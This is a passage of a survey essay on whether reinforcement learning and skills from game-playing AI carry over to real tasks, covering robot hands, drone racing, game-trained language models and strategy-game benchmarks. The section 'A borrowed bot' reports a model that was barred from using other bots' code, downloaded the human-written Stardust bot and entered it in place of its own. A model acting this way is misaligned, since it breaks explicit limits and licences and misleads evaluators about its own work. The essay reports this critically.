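METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR was still updating in 2026, describes the test tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. It also reports a follow-up study in which agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

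### What games still offer

Researchers can learn things from a game that they couldn't learn from an agent running a shop. Every match of Dota has a clear result, so OpenAI could measure whether a change to the network had helped. Nobody lost wages when OpenAI Five lost at The International. A year of running a shop gives one result, and if it is bad, the owner can't easily tell whether the agent, the weather or roadworks caused it.

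Simulated tasks also let researchers add one difficulty at a time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on four tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a moving cart and making three kinds of simulated body walk. Delaying the agent's actions or observations by up to 20 steps worsened performance. Delaying the reward did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, except in the hardest task, where performance fell quickly. Adding meaningless numbers to the observations had little effect. In three of the four tasks, the agents still reached their best performance, though sometimes more slowly.

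That last result is a reason not to judge a task by how many values an agent observes, as comparisons of Dota with Go often do. The agents did worse when Dulac-Arnold and colleagues applied several difficulties together, failing quickly even when the difficulties were mild. A test that adds difficulties one at a time can therefore make a real task look easier than it is.

The rules of a game can change too. Valve kept changing Dota while OpenAI Five was learning it, but OpenAI's engineers knew when a new version had arrived, adapted the network where necessary and trained it further before it played in public. People dealt with the unexpected part of each change for the agent. If an agent runs a shop and finds the street closed on Monday morning, it has to open that morning, without waiting to be retrained.

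Researchers could build games that give the agent this job. Samothrakis and colleagues propose training agents on ordinary chess, then testing them on unfamiliar variants and finally on backgammon or poker, with only five or ten demonstration games and no simulator to plan with. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) finds that existing tests of continual learning often change in unnatural ways and don't make the world much bigger than the agent. It proposes two criteria for better tests. The designer of such a game would still know the range of possible surprises, but the agent would not.

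### A difference of degree or of kind?

Most of these differences from Dota are differences of degree. A simulator can be more or less accurate, data more or less plentiful, and a mistake more or less expensive. Engineers can improve each of these with money and time, as they did for self-driving cars, and each improvement brings the task closer to the conditions that Berner and colleagues set. Irreversible mistakes are a borderline case, because one bad order only loses money, whereas bankruptcy ends the repeated attempts that trial and error requires.

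The missing score and the missing list of possibilities seem to be a different kind of problem, one that more computing can't solve. Data about milk and bread can't show whether the owner would give up £3,000 of profit to close on Sundays, and the owner may not have decided yet. Running a simulator a million times more often doesn't add an event that its builders never imagined.

Even this difference depends on how much of the job the owner hands over. If the owner fixes the range of products, lets the agent choose only prices between 80 pence and £2, and asks for as much profit as possible by 31 December, the job becomes something like a game with a poor simulator, and reinforcement learning might do it well. The owner would still have to notice if customers were leaving or the freezer needed replacing, and change the agent's instructions before the year ended.

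## Have methods and skills carried over from games to real tasks?

In 2018 OpenAI promised to judge its Dota system by its application to real tasks, but it did not explain what would count as an application. The agent that beat OG might itself have been used for other tasks. OpenAI might have reused the algorithm and software that trained it. Or playing games might teach a model general skills, such as planning or weighing odds, that help it with other tasks.

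### The agent

OpenAI Five seems never to have been used outside Dota. Two days after the match against OG, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the system from competition and mentioned no other use for it. Berner and colleagues don't report one in their later account either.

OpenAI's Dota agent would have been hard to use for anything else, because its inputs described heroes, creeps and towers, and its outputs were Dota commands. If an engineer connected a warehouse robot's sensors to those inputs, the network would process the distance to a shelf as, say, an enemy's health. The closest the agent came to a new task was playing Dota alongside human teammates, which OpenAI called "zero-shot transfer learning" because the agent succeeded without training for it.

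### A robot hand learns to turn a block

OpenAI reused Rapid, the software that ran the matches and updated the network. In June 2018, it described Rapid as a general-purpose training system that could work with any environment built to OpenAI's standard interface, Gym. A few weeks later, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reported using Rapid to train a robot hand, with the same version of PPO as OpenAI Five "without any modifications".

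The five-fingered hand had to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. After each success, it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row.

Learning this takes years of practice, and the real hand often broke, so Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the policy entirely in a simulator. The simulator only roughly matched the real hand. For example, it turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons. A policy trained in a single inaccurate simulator can learn to depend on its errors, so they varied the simulator during training, a technique called domain randomisation.

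They first measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match it as closely as they could. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new physical properties at random and kept them until the episode ended. The block's size varied by up to 5% in either direction, friction by 30%, and the weight of the block and the parts of the hand by 50%. The simulator also added sensor errors, delays and small random pushes during the episode.

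The policy never received the values the program had drawn. Like OpenAI Five, it had an LSTM memory, so it could estimate from the first few seconds how the block behaved. The researchers trained the policy π to maximize its average reward R(π, ξ) over many draws, where ξ is one draw of all the properties. They then ran the policy on the real hand without further training, since the real hand should behave like one more variation.

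They tested how much each kind of variation mattered by leaving it out and running ten trials on the real hand:

| Training simulator | Median number of targets reached in a row |
|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| No sensor errors | 8.5 |
| Fixed physical properties | 2 |
| No delays, pushes or similar disturbances | 2 |
| No variations | 0 |

With all variations, the best trial on the real hand reached the limit of 50 targets and the worst reached only one. The median in simulation was 50, so the real hand still did much worse. When cameras rather than attached markers located the block, the median on the real hand was 11.5.

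Memory also mattered, as a policy without it reached a median of only 3.5 targets. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the LSTM's contents whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. Training in the randomised simulation required about 100 years of experience, compared with three in the fixed one, but Rapid could generate 100 years in about 50 hours.

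However, the policy had not learned to handle objects in general. After further training with an eight-sided prism, it reached a median of five targets. With a ball, the researchers never got more than a few rotations in a row.

### The Rubik's Cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used Rapid again for an object that was harder to manipulate. They trained the policy for several months on about 13,000 years of experience. Ordinary solver software computed which faces to turn, so the policy had to learn only how to turn them.

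Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months of trial and error, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it. Training started with a single simulator based on measurements of the real hand. The program regularly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and checked how well the policy performed there. It widened the range if performance was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if performance was below a lower one. The simulation therefore grew more varied as the policy improved.

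A full test required 43 successful steps, of which 26 turned a face and 17 turned the whole cube over. The researchers gave each policy ten trials:

| Training and sensing | Completed half the steps | Completed all the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, cube with built-in sensors | 0% | 0% |
| Best automatic ranges, cube with built-in sensors | 60% | 20% |
| Best automatic ranges, cameras only | 20% | 0% |

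The best policy trained for far longer than the one with hand-chosen ranges, so the table exaggerates the benefit of automation. Two successes in ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even so, the policy must have been quite reliable at each step. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 in a row would require a success rate of 96% per step. Completing a long physical task reliably would require a much higher rate per step.

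The experiment also showed that such a skill is easily lost. When Akkaya and colleagues retested the 2018 block-turning policy after changing the hand and its surroundings, its median fell from 13 targets to two, although the task was the same. The best block-turning policy with automatic ranges reached a median of 42 on the new set-up. The best Rubik's Cube policy, which they trained separately, could still turn the cube and its faces when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, but they didn't measure how often it succeeded.

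The training method had clearly carried over from Dota to handling a physical object. But OpenAI's stated test was application to real tasks, and these were laboratory demonstrations in which a person could pick up the cube if it was dropped and start again.

### PPO and language models

PPO became far more widely used in training language models. OpenAI published the algorithm in 2017, before it had an agent for five-a-side Dota, so PPO was not a product of that project. OpenAI Five mainly showed how well PPO worked with a very large amount of computing power.

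A language model trained only to continue text often ignores what a user wants. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. People first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

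1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point means a probability of 73%. PPO then changed the language model to produce answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it close to the model it had started from, because otherwise it might have found odd answers that the reward model overrated. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

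This method supplies part of what the shop in the previous section lacked. The owner may not be able to write a formula for a good reply to a complaint, but can still say which of two replies is better. The method helps less with decisions whose results take months to appear.

This use shares little with Dota besides the algorithm. An episode is a single answer, there is no opponent, and nothing changes while the model is writing.

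By 2026, researchers had several alternatives to PPO. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far each update can go, but it generates several answers to one question and compares their rewards instead of using a network to estimate future reward. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, GRPO subtracts the average of 0.25 from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

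### Drones against champions

Drone racing has more in common with Dota. A pilot steers through a series of gates, sees only what the drone's camera shows, and can't pause to think. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous drone called Swift. Training its policy with PPO in a simulator took less than an hour on a desktop computer.

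Kaufmann and colleagues relied less on random variation than OpenAI had. They flew the real drone around the track, recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions, and added these differences to the simulator for further training. A few flights were enough, because a drone on a fixed track behaves much the same way each time.

Swift then raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. Each race lasted three laps, and the humans had a week to practise beforehand.

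| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If both sides were equally good, one or the other would win at least 15 about 42% of the time, so the count alone isn't strong evidence that Swift was better. Its fastest race time, about half a second ahead of the best human time, is better evidence. Faster reactions probably helped, as with OpenAI Five. Swift's reaction delay was about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. The human pilots coped better with the unexpected, because they could sometimes continue after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

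That contest took place on the researchers' own track. In April 2025, a drone entered by Delft University of Technology won a knockout contest against human pilots in Abu Dhabi, beating three former champions of the Drone Champions League. The organisers had designed both the course and the drone, which used a single forward-facing camera.

The robot hand and the racing drones had a lot in common with OpenAI Five. A program could check whether each attempt had succeeded, an attempt lasted seconds or minutes, and a failure required repairs at worst. Physics was predictable enough for engineers to narrow the gap between the simulator and the real machine by varying or correcting the simulation. These successes show that the methods that worked in Dota can suit some real-world tasks. They don't extend to tasks in which nobody can write down the goal or simulate the people involved.

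### Training general models on games

A general model can answer questions about almost anything, unlike a racing drone's policy, which can do little besides race. Researchers can therefore train a general model on games and check whether it improves at tasks that look quite different.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play three simple text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The models earned a reward for winning and saw no maths problems during this training. Liu and colleagues then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly of maths and science questions.

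A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% after training on three games, and to 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone. When the same model instead learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, it reached 39.7%.

Getting better at a game was not enough to produce these gains. Another copy of the model, trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning benchmarks than the model trained by self-play. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit the way that one opponent played.

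The researchers also looked for shared habits of reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. This is consistent with some habits carrying over, but it doesn't prove that the games created them. Another language model classified the reasoning, and working through cases is common in maths anyway.

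The models that gained most had received little or no earlier training in reasoning. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. The games may therefore have brought out abilities the weaker models had already picked up from text, rather than adding new ones.

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that can also read images, on two games. In one, it had to choose the best and worst moves for a snake competing with another snake. In the other, it had to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training, the model's average rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on three maths benchmarks and from 44.8% to 57.1% on two geometry benchmarks. Its score on arithmetic questions about pictures of three-dimensional objects rose from 54.9% to 81.7%.

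As a control, Xie and colleagues trained the model on a version of the snake game that rewarded randomly chosen moves. Its average across the three kinds of test was 49.4%, compared with 49.1% before training and 62.3% after ordinary training on the game. So practice at producing answers in the right format doesn't explain the gain. The prompts had included mathematical hints, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, but the model still reached 59.5% without them.

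Other comparisons make the result look less specific to games. MM-Eureka, a model trained on maths problems, scored 79.3% on the picture questions, nearly as high as the game-trained model's score. Its geometry average was far lower, at 28.4%, mainly because it scored 3.8% on one of the two benchmarks, where the original model had scored 45.6%. A drop that large may reflect a problem with how it gave its answers.

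Skills did not carry over evenly to other games either. The trained model's combined score on seven Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but *Ms. Pac-Man* accounted for 700 points of the increase. In *Breakout*, the model's score fell from nine to zero.

### A comparison with maths and code

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared equal amounts of training on games and on more conventional problems, which neither of the earlier studies did. It trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 maths problems or 100 programming problems, using the same settings. The games, which appear as grids of text symbols, include puzzles, arcade games and exploration. All the copies then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and problems.

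| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Maths | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The game-trained model led the maths-trained one by 1.19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Reasoning Gym also has a category of games, which was among those where the game-trained model did best, so the test partly resembled its training. It is safer to conclude that games worked about as well as maths here.

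Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the models on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software bugs. This was the closest any of these studies came to paid work, and the changes in performance were inconclusive.

Training in a simulated environment does not always improve a model's performance on other tasks. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a language model learned to carry out household tasks in a text-based world called ALFWorld. Imitating example runs lowered its score on difficult science questions by 6.91 percentage points. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning left its maths and science scores roughly where they had been before any training. The paper's own method, which also trains critical reasoning, produced the highest scores on both.

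*STRATAGEM* (2026) suggests that such mixed results arise because a reward for winning doesn't distinguish a sound general argument from a trick that works in only one game. Its training method gives extra weight to games in which the model reasons more abstractly, and the paper reports substantial gains in maths, general reasoning and programming. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trains small models on tic-tac-toe with GRPO and tracks how their internal representations change, to find out whether they learn to reason or only respond to surface features of the prompt.

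All the gains in these studies were measured on benchmarks, mostly on questions with one correct answer. A model that gets better at geometry won't necessarily get better at planning a delivery route. The games were also much simpler than Dota. Most were turn-based and short, and none required a model to cooperate with four teammates in real time.

### Karpathy and Google DeepMind

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that games were ever a good route to general intelligence. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the field's early focus on games, including OpenAI's, a misstep. He had wanted agents that could do something like an accountant's job, and didn't see how work on games would lead to them.

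Karpathy was equally critical of Universe, the alternative he had worked on at OpenAI, in which agents used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it came too early. The agents began with no knowledge of language or the world, so they clicked at random and almost never earned a reward. In his view, researchers needed to build language models first and then teach them to act.

Google DeepMind still considers simulated worlds important for reaching general intelligence. In August 2025 it presented Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a written description and lets a user or an agent move around in it. The company said such models could help by giving agents an unlimited supply of places to practise. That November it presented SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind expects skills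 such as navigation and tool use to be useful for robots later.

These positions differ less than they first appear to, because SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a general model, and so starts with the knowledge that Karpathy says earlier agents lacked. The studies by Liu, Xie, Creus Castanyer and their colleagues also began with pretrained models. None of this work shows that an agent that started with games alone, as OpenAI Five did, could make much progress on real tasks.

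People still disagree about how much practice in simulated worlds can add. Genie 3 might reduce the cost of building simulators, which was one of the main objections to using them for a small business. But a generated world can be wrong in the same way as the simulated milk customers, and an agent that practises in it for long enough may learn to exploit the errors. When DeepMind introduced Genie 3, the model could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, and the company listed interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Both limits matter for work like an accountant's, which depends on what clients, colleagues and tax officials do over months.

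## Do game scores show how well general models do real work?

A company choosing a model to keep its accounts can't easily try ten of them on real clients. If the models that play games best were also best at real work, the company could compare them in a game instead, at little cost and with no risk to anyone.

### What a stand-in has to do

A good stand-in ranks systems in the order that the real task would, and its scores predict how well each system will do there. Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

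ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. It equals 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose four models play a game, and each then runs a shop for a month:

| Model | Games won | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −£100 |
| B | 70% | −£200 |
| C | 50% | −£400 |
| D | 30% | −£300 |

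Only C and D swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The model that is best at the game is also the best shopkeeper, but every model loses money, and you can't tell that from a 90% win rate. Predicting profit from win rates requires first having several models run real shops.

Ranking AI systems by game score can mislead about real work if some of them were built for the game. OpenAI Five would almost certainly rank above every current general model at Dota, although it can't do anything else. Game scores can indicate how well systems do real work, if at all, only among systems that nobody built for the game.

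### Brood War Bench

*StarCraft: Brood War*, released in 1998, preceded *StarCraft II*, the game that AlphaStar played. Like Dota, it has a hidden map and runs in real time. In September 2026, the developer Ben Swerdlow reported on 171 matches between general models in *Brood War Bench*. The models played through coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some appeared several times, with different settings for how much they reason.

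| Model and setting | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
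| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

The totals fit a tournament in which each of 19 entries played every other entry once, since 19 × 18 / 2 = 171. If so, two of Astra's 18 wins were against Astra at lower settings.

Despite that perfect record, Swerdlow judged that no model played beyond a beginner's level. He thought a human beginner who knew one simple early attack would have won every game. This is one developer's judgement, and the leaderboard includes no human players to test it, but his descriptions of the matches support it. Astra and related models often sent a single worker across the map to harass the enemy base. This worked well because the opponent would spend dozens of seconds reasoning about the worker while everything else stood still. The same models sent soldiers into defended bases one or two at a time instead of gathering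 an army.

Claude Fable focused most on developing its economy and reaching advanced units, and it won one match with flying units. xAI's Grok 4.6 gave six batches of commands in one 43-minute match and never produced a fighting unit.

Astra, the strongest of these beginners, does extremely well at other tasks. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The publication's writers also had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens trying it on practical programming work. They counted it among a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Their verdict on its programming is an impression rather than a measurement, and other programmers may disagree, but the mathematics score is hard to dismiss.

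Strategy games and mathematics problems seem to demand largely different abilities, and a system can be far ahead in either. Astra solves mathematics problems that defeat most mathematicians, but it plays a real-time strategy game worse than specialised networks did in 2019. Those networks couldn't have added two typed numbers. Astra therefore doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty that runs from Go through Dota to real work, on which a system that manages the later stages must have passed the earlier ones.

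Brood War Bench might still put general models in the right order. The newest and most expensive models ranked highest, and the cheap Luna won only as many games as it lost. With 18 games each, small differences could easily be luck, such as Sol winning 13 games at its medium setting and 11 at its highest. Even Astra's 18 wins in 18 games are compatible with a true win rate of about 82%. But almost any test would roughly rank models of different generations, and buyers usually have to choose between models of similar ability.

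### Is the clock to blame?

If general models lose only because they respond too slowly, their scores may be a poor measure of how well they do work where a minute's delay doesn't matter. Swerdlow found that older models treated Brood War as a turn-based game, and the enemy destroyed them while they were reasoning. Newer models sometimes did the same, though they took more account of their reasoning time. Astra took 12.6 actions per minute, or about one every five seconds, whereas the 2018 version of OpenAI Five took more than 150 per minute.

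Speed doesn't fully explain the results. Astra won more games at its highest setting than at its lowest, even though it took half as many actions per minute. Grok produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning in its 43-minute match, which would have taken about nine minutes at the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured for a different model. Unless Grok was far slower than that model, it did little reasoning or playing for most of the match.

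General models also play badly in some turn-based games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models at Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Their opponent was a strong but imperfect program that searched ahead before each move. Each frontier model played ten games and won none. The models lost after making an average of 10.3 moves. With perfect play by both sides, each side would have made at least 20, so the models were already making mistakes in the opening. Their exact win rates are uncertain, because a model that could win a quarter of such games would still lose all ten about 6% of the time. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, two much simpler games, most of the smaller models tested made between four and twelve mistakes per 100 moves.

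The software around the models may also keep them from playing as well as they could. Codex often divided a Brood War match among several copies of the model, one each to run the economy, produce units and command the army. The copies shared very little information, so the one commanding the army sent each new soldier straight into battle, even though the others planned to build a larger force. OpenAI Five avoided this problem because its five copies received nearly the same information.

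Swerdlow has some evidence for this reading. When he helped direct Codex, it timed its attacks much better and its copies worked together. The project had started as a version of Brood War that people could play only by instructing an agent. His friends, who had played only a couple of StarCraft games before, did surprisingly well at it, sometimes just by telling the agent to attack. So the models could carry out an attack but were poor at deciding when to make one. Better software might fix that, but if its designers built in their own knowledge of StarCraft, the score would partly measure that knowledge.

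A match against professionals would be a much harder test. In November 2025, Musk proposed that xAI's next model, Grok 5, play the best human team at *League of Legends*, a five-a-side game very similar to Dota, during 2026. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera and would react and click no faster than a person. T1, the Korean team that had just won the world championship, accepted. These terms would remove the advantages in data and precision that critics of OpenAI Five had objected to. But nobody had set a date by April 2026, and Swerdlow's tournament in September still used Grok 4.6, which played far below the level of a professional team.

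### Writing the player instead of playing

A program can play Brood War at full speed even if a slow model wrote it. In *LLM Skirmish*, an earlier contest based on this idea, models wrote code to control units in a strategy game for programmers. The contest lists Claude Opus 4.5 in first place, with 85 wins and 15 losses.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) applies the idea to Brood War. Each model has one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game. During that hour, the model can play practice matches, read reports on them and improve its code. Ten models wrote five bots each. These 50 bots then played six games against each other and against twelve bots that people had written, nine competitive ones and three simple demonstration bots.

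The score comes from ratings like those in chess. If a bot has rating R and its opponent Rᵢ, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. McPheeters averages this chance over the twelve human-written bots, then rescales it so that the weakest demonstration bot gets 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, gets 100. If these two would win 10% and 90% of such games on average, a bot that would win half of them scores 100 × (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50.

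Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first place, GPT-6 Sol was close behind, and the rest were clearly further back. No model matched Stardust.

McPheeters reports that StarSkirmish scores correlate strongly with four public tests of programming, and concludes that StarSkirmish measures useful abilities. This is plausible because StarSkirmish is itself a programming task, with a goal, test runs and a deadline, but the evidence is weak. One of the two tests with the strongest correlation covers only six of the ten models, and a rank correlation across six models must reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation. McPheeters also has a commercial interest in StarSkirmish, having partnered with a company to offer it as a training environment.

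The correlation is also weak evidence about games in general. StarSkirmish and Brood War Bench use the same game, but a model succeeds in StarSkirmish by writing good code and in Brood War Bench by watching and reacting. If StarSkirmish scores predict how well a model does professional software work, it will be because the test requires coding, not because it uses StarCraft.

### A borrowed bot

In early October 2026, Astra and Opus 5.5 competed in Hillclimb, a version of StarSkirmish in which each model improves its bot until it can beat stronger and stronger opponents. According to Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, the models could practise against the human-written bots but were explicitly forbidden to read their source code. After a run of losses, Astra reportedly downloaded Stardust, an existing bot, and had it play instead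 of its own, which the scoring system was not designed to handle.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes McPheeters announcing that he was restoring Astra's earlier code and letting it continue. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft en utilisant le bot* adds that a few hours later Astra's own bot was beating some of the top programs, though not consistently. Two days after the incident, McPheeters posted that Astra had failed to avoid a score of 0–1,000.

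Nobody has shown that anything like frustration played a part in the download, though headlines give it as the cause. A model that was told to win and could get a much better program from the internet might download it without any frustration.

If nobody had noticed, Astra would have been credited with the work of Bruce Nielsen, who wrote Stardust in 2020. Programmers often have good reason to use someone else's published code, but the rules here forbade it. So did the bot's licence, which, as Bauer notes, bars people from entering modified copies in StarCraft competitions without Nielsen's consent. An employer would want to know whether a model respects limits like these. The incident was informative because it happened in the programming environment around the game. Dota matches could not show whether a model respects such limits, because OpenAI Five's list of actions contained no way to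 break the rules.

### Games that nobody has practised

Scores in well-known games are also hard to interpret because a general model's training data may include a lot of writing about those games. Testing models on unfamiliar games reduces this problem and is more like starting a new job.

In a 2026 paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argue that when a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They propose testing whether a model can play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online game shop, or Apple's App Store with no more practice than a person would need. People usually work out a new game in under ten hours, while a program that learns by curiosity-driven trial and error may need four million key presses to finish one, or about 37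 hours of continuous play.

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a small scale. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from the same two shops, and people played and corrected each one until it worked and was fun. The researchers then recruited 106 people online to play ten games each, for two minutes per game, so about ten or eleven people played each game. Seven general models played every game three times. The game paused after each second of play to let the model choose its next actions.

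Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.5 overall. This is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the 100 game scores together and taking the hundredth root, with any score below 1 counted as 1. A few near-zero scores pull it down sharply. For example, a model that scores 25 in two thirds of the games and 1 in the rest has an ordinary average of 17 but a geometric mean of 25^(2/3), or 8.5. The actual results were similar, with the models making some progress in about two thirds of the games, mostly scoring 10 to 30, and almost none in the others. They beat the median human in a handful of simple games that rewarded quick execution of an obvious strategy.

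The pauses rule out slow responses as a simple explanation, although each model still chose its actions for a whole second of play at a time. To check whether this held the models back, Ying and colleagues looked separately at puzzles and other games that don't need fast reactions, and found little difference. The models did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out unstated rules, and the more of these abilities a game combined, the worse they did.

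*AI GameStore* shows a large gap between models and people, but it is less useful for choosing a model. The differences among the top six models were too small to distinguish from chance, even though at least one of them was a smaller, cheaper version of a leading model. When nearly all models score about equally badly on a test, their scores can't predict which one will be better at a job.

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) is also limited by its use of weak models. It tested GPT-4o-mini on 118 small games with up to five levels each, and the model failed most of the levels, although they were conceptually simple for people. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so this result is no longer good evidence of what general models can do.

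### From half a percent to nearly everything

The most surprising progress has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. They score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. The best general model scored about 0.5% at release, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

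In September the foundation tested Astra twice. With the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves, Astra scored 62.7%. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task, it scored 99.9%. Latent Space reported only the higher figure.

Changing the harness therefore added 37 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models, because they all use the same software. The 99.9% could be more relevant to a company that would use OpenAI's features for its own long tasks.

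These results make the claim that failure in an unseen game is almost certain out of date, at least for small games that wait for the player. They don't meet Togelius's challenge, because the games on Steam are much longer and many run in real time. A programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that can finish one such game, *Gambonanza*, without any prior knowledge of it. He finished it in about two hours on his first attempt.

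Togelius and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models that are poor at new games can be good at programming. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their view that programming resembles a game with clear rules, well-defined goals and quick feedback from testing, and that models have had a huge amount of practice at it. On that view, a model that fails at new games may be unable to handle less orderly work, even if it programs well.

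This is a reasonable answer to anyone who cites Astra's programming as proof that games don't matter. But the warning only follows if an unfamiliar video game is easier than unfamiliar work in every respect that matters, and for a general model it may not be. A new video game requires quick visual judgement and good timing, which models are bad at, whereas a new office job comes with documents and colleagues who answer questions in plain language, which suits them. People find games easy partly because designers fit them to human eyes, hands and intuitions.

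### How much of Pokémon was the model?

In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a 1996 role-playing game that doesn't advance until the player acts. Language models' training data includes many guides to the game. An independent developer wrote the software that connected Gemini to it. The software supplied information from the game's memory, so Gemini didn't have to rely on reading the screen, and let the model call on specialised helpers for tasks such as finding a route through a maze.

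According to Google's technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro first finished Pokémon Blue in 813 hours, while the developer was still improving the software that connected the model to the game. A second run with the finished software took about 406 hours. A person typically needs fewer than 30. Two runs are too few to show how much of the time saved was due to the software, but the model was the same in both. NYU Tandon notes that successes like this often depend on elaborate software made for one game, and that performance drops sharply without it.

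Such help can be legitimate in an office, where companies also give their staff databases, forms and checklists. But the Pokémon result isn't good evidence about a different task if nobody has built the equivalent of a route finder for it.

### Correlations between tests

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), by Lanxiang Hu and colleagues, tested a group of models on six existing games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, and compared their scores with those on other tests. Scores in *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated with scores in mathematics and programming, while *Ace Attorney* scores correlated more with those on language tests.

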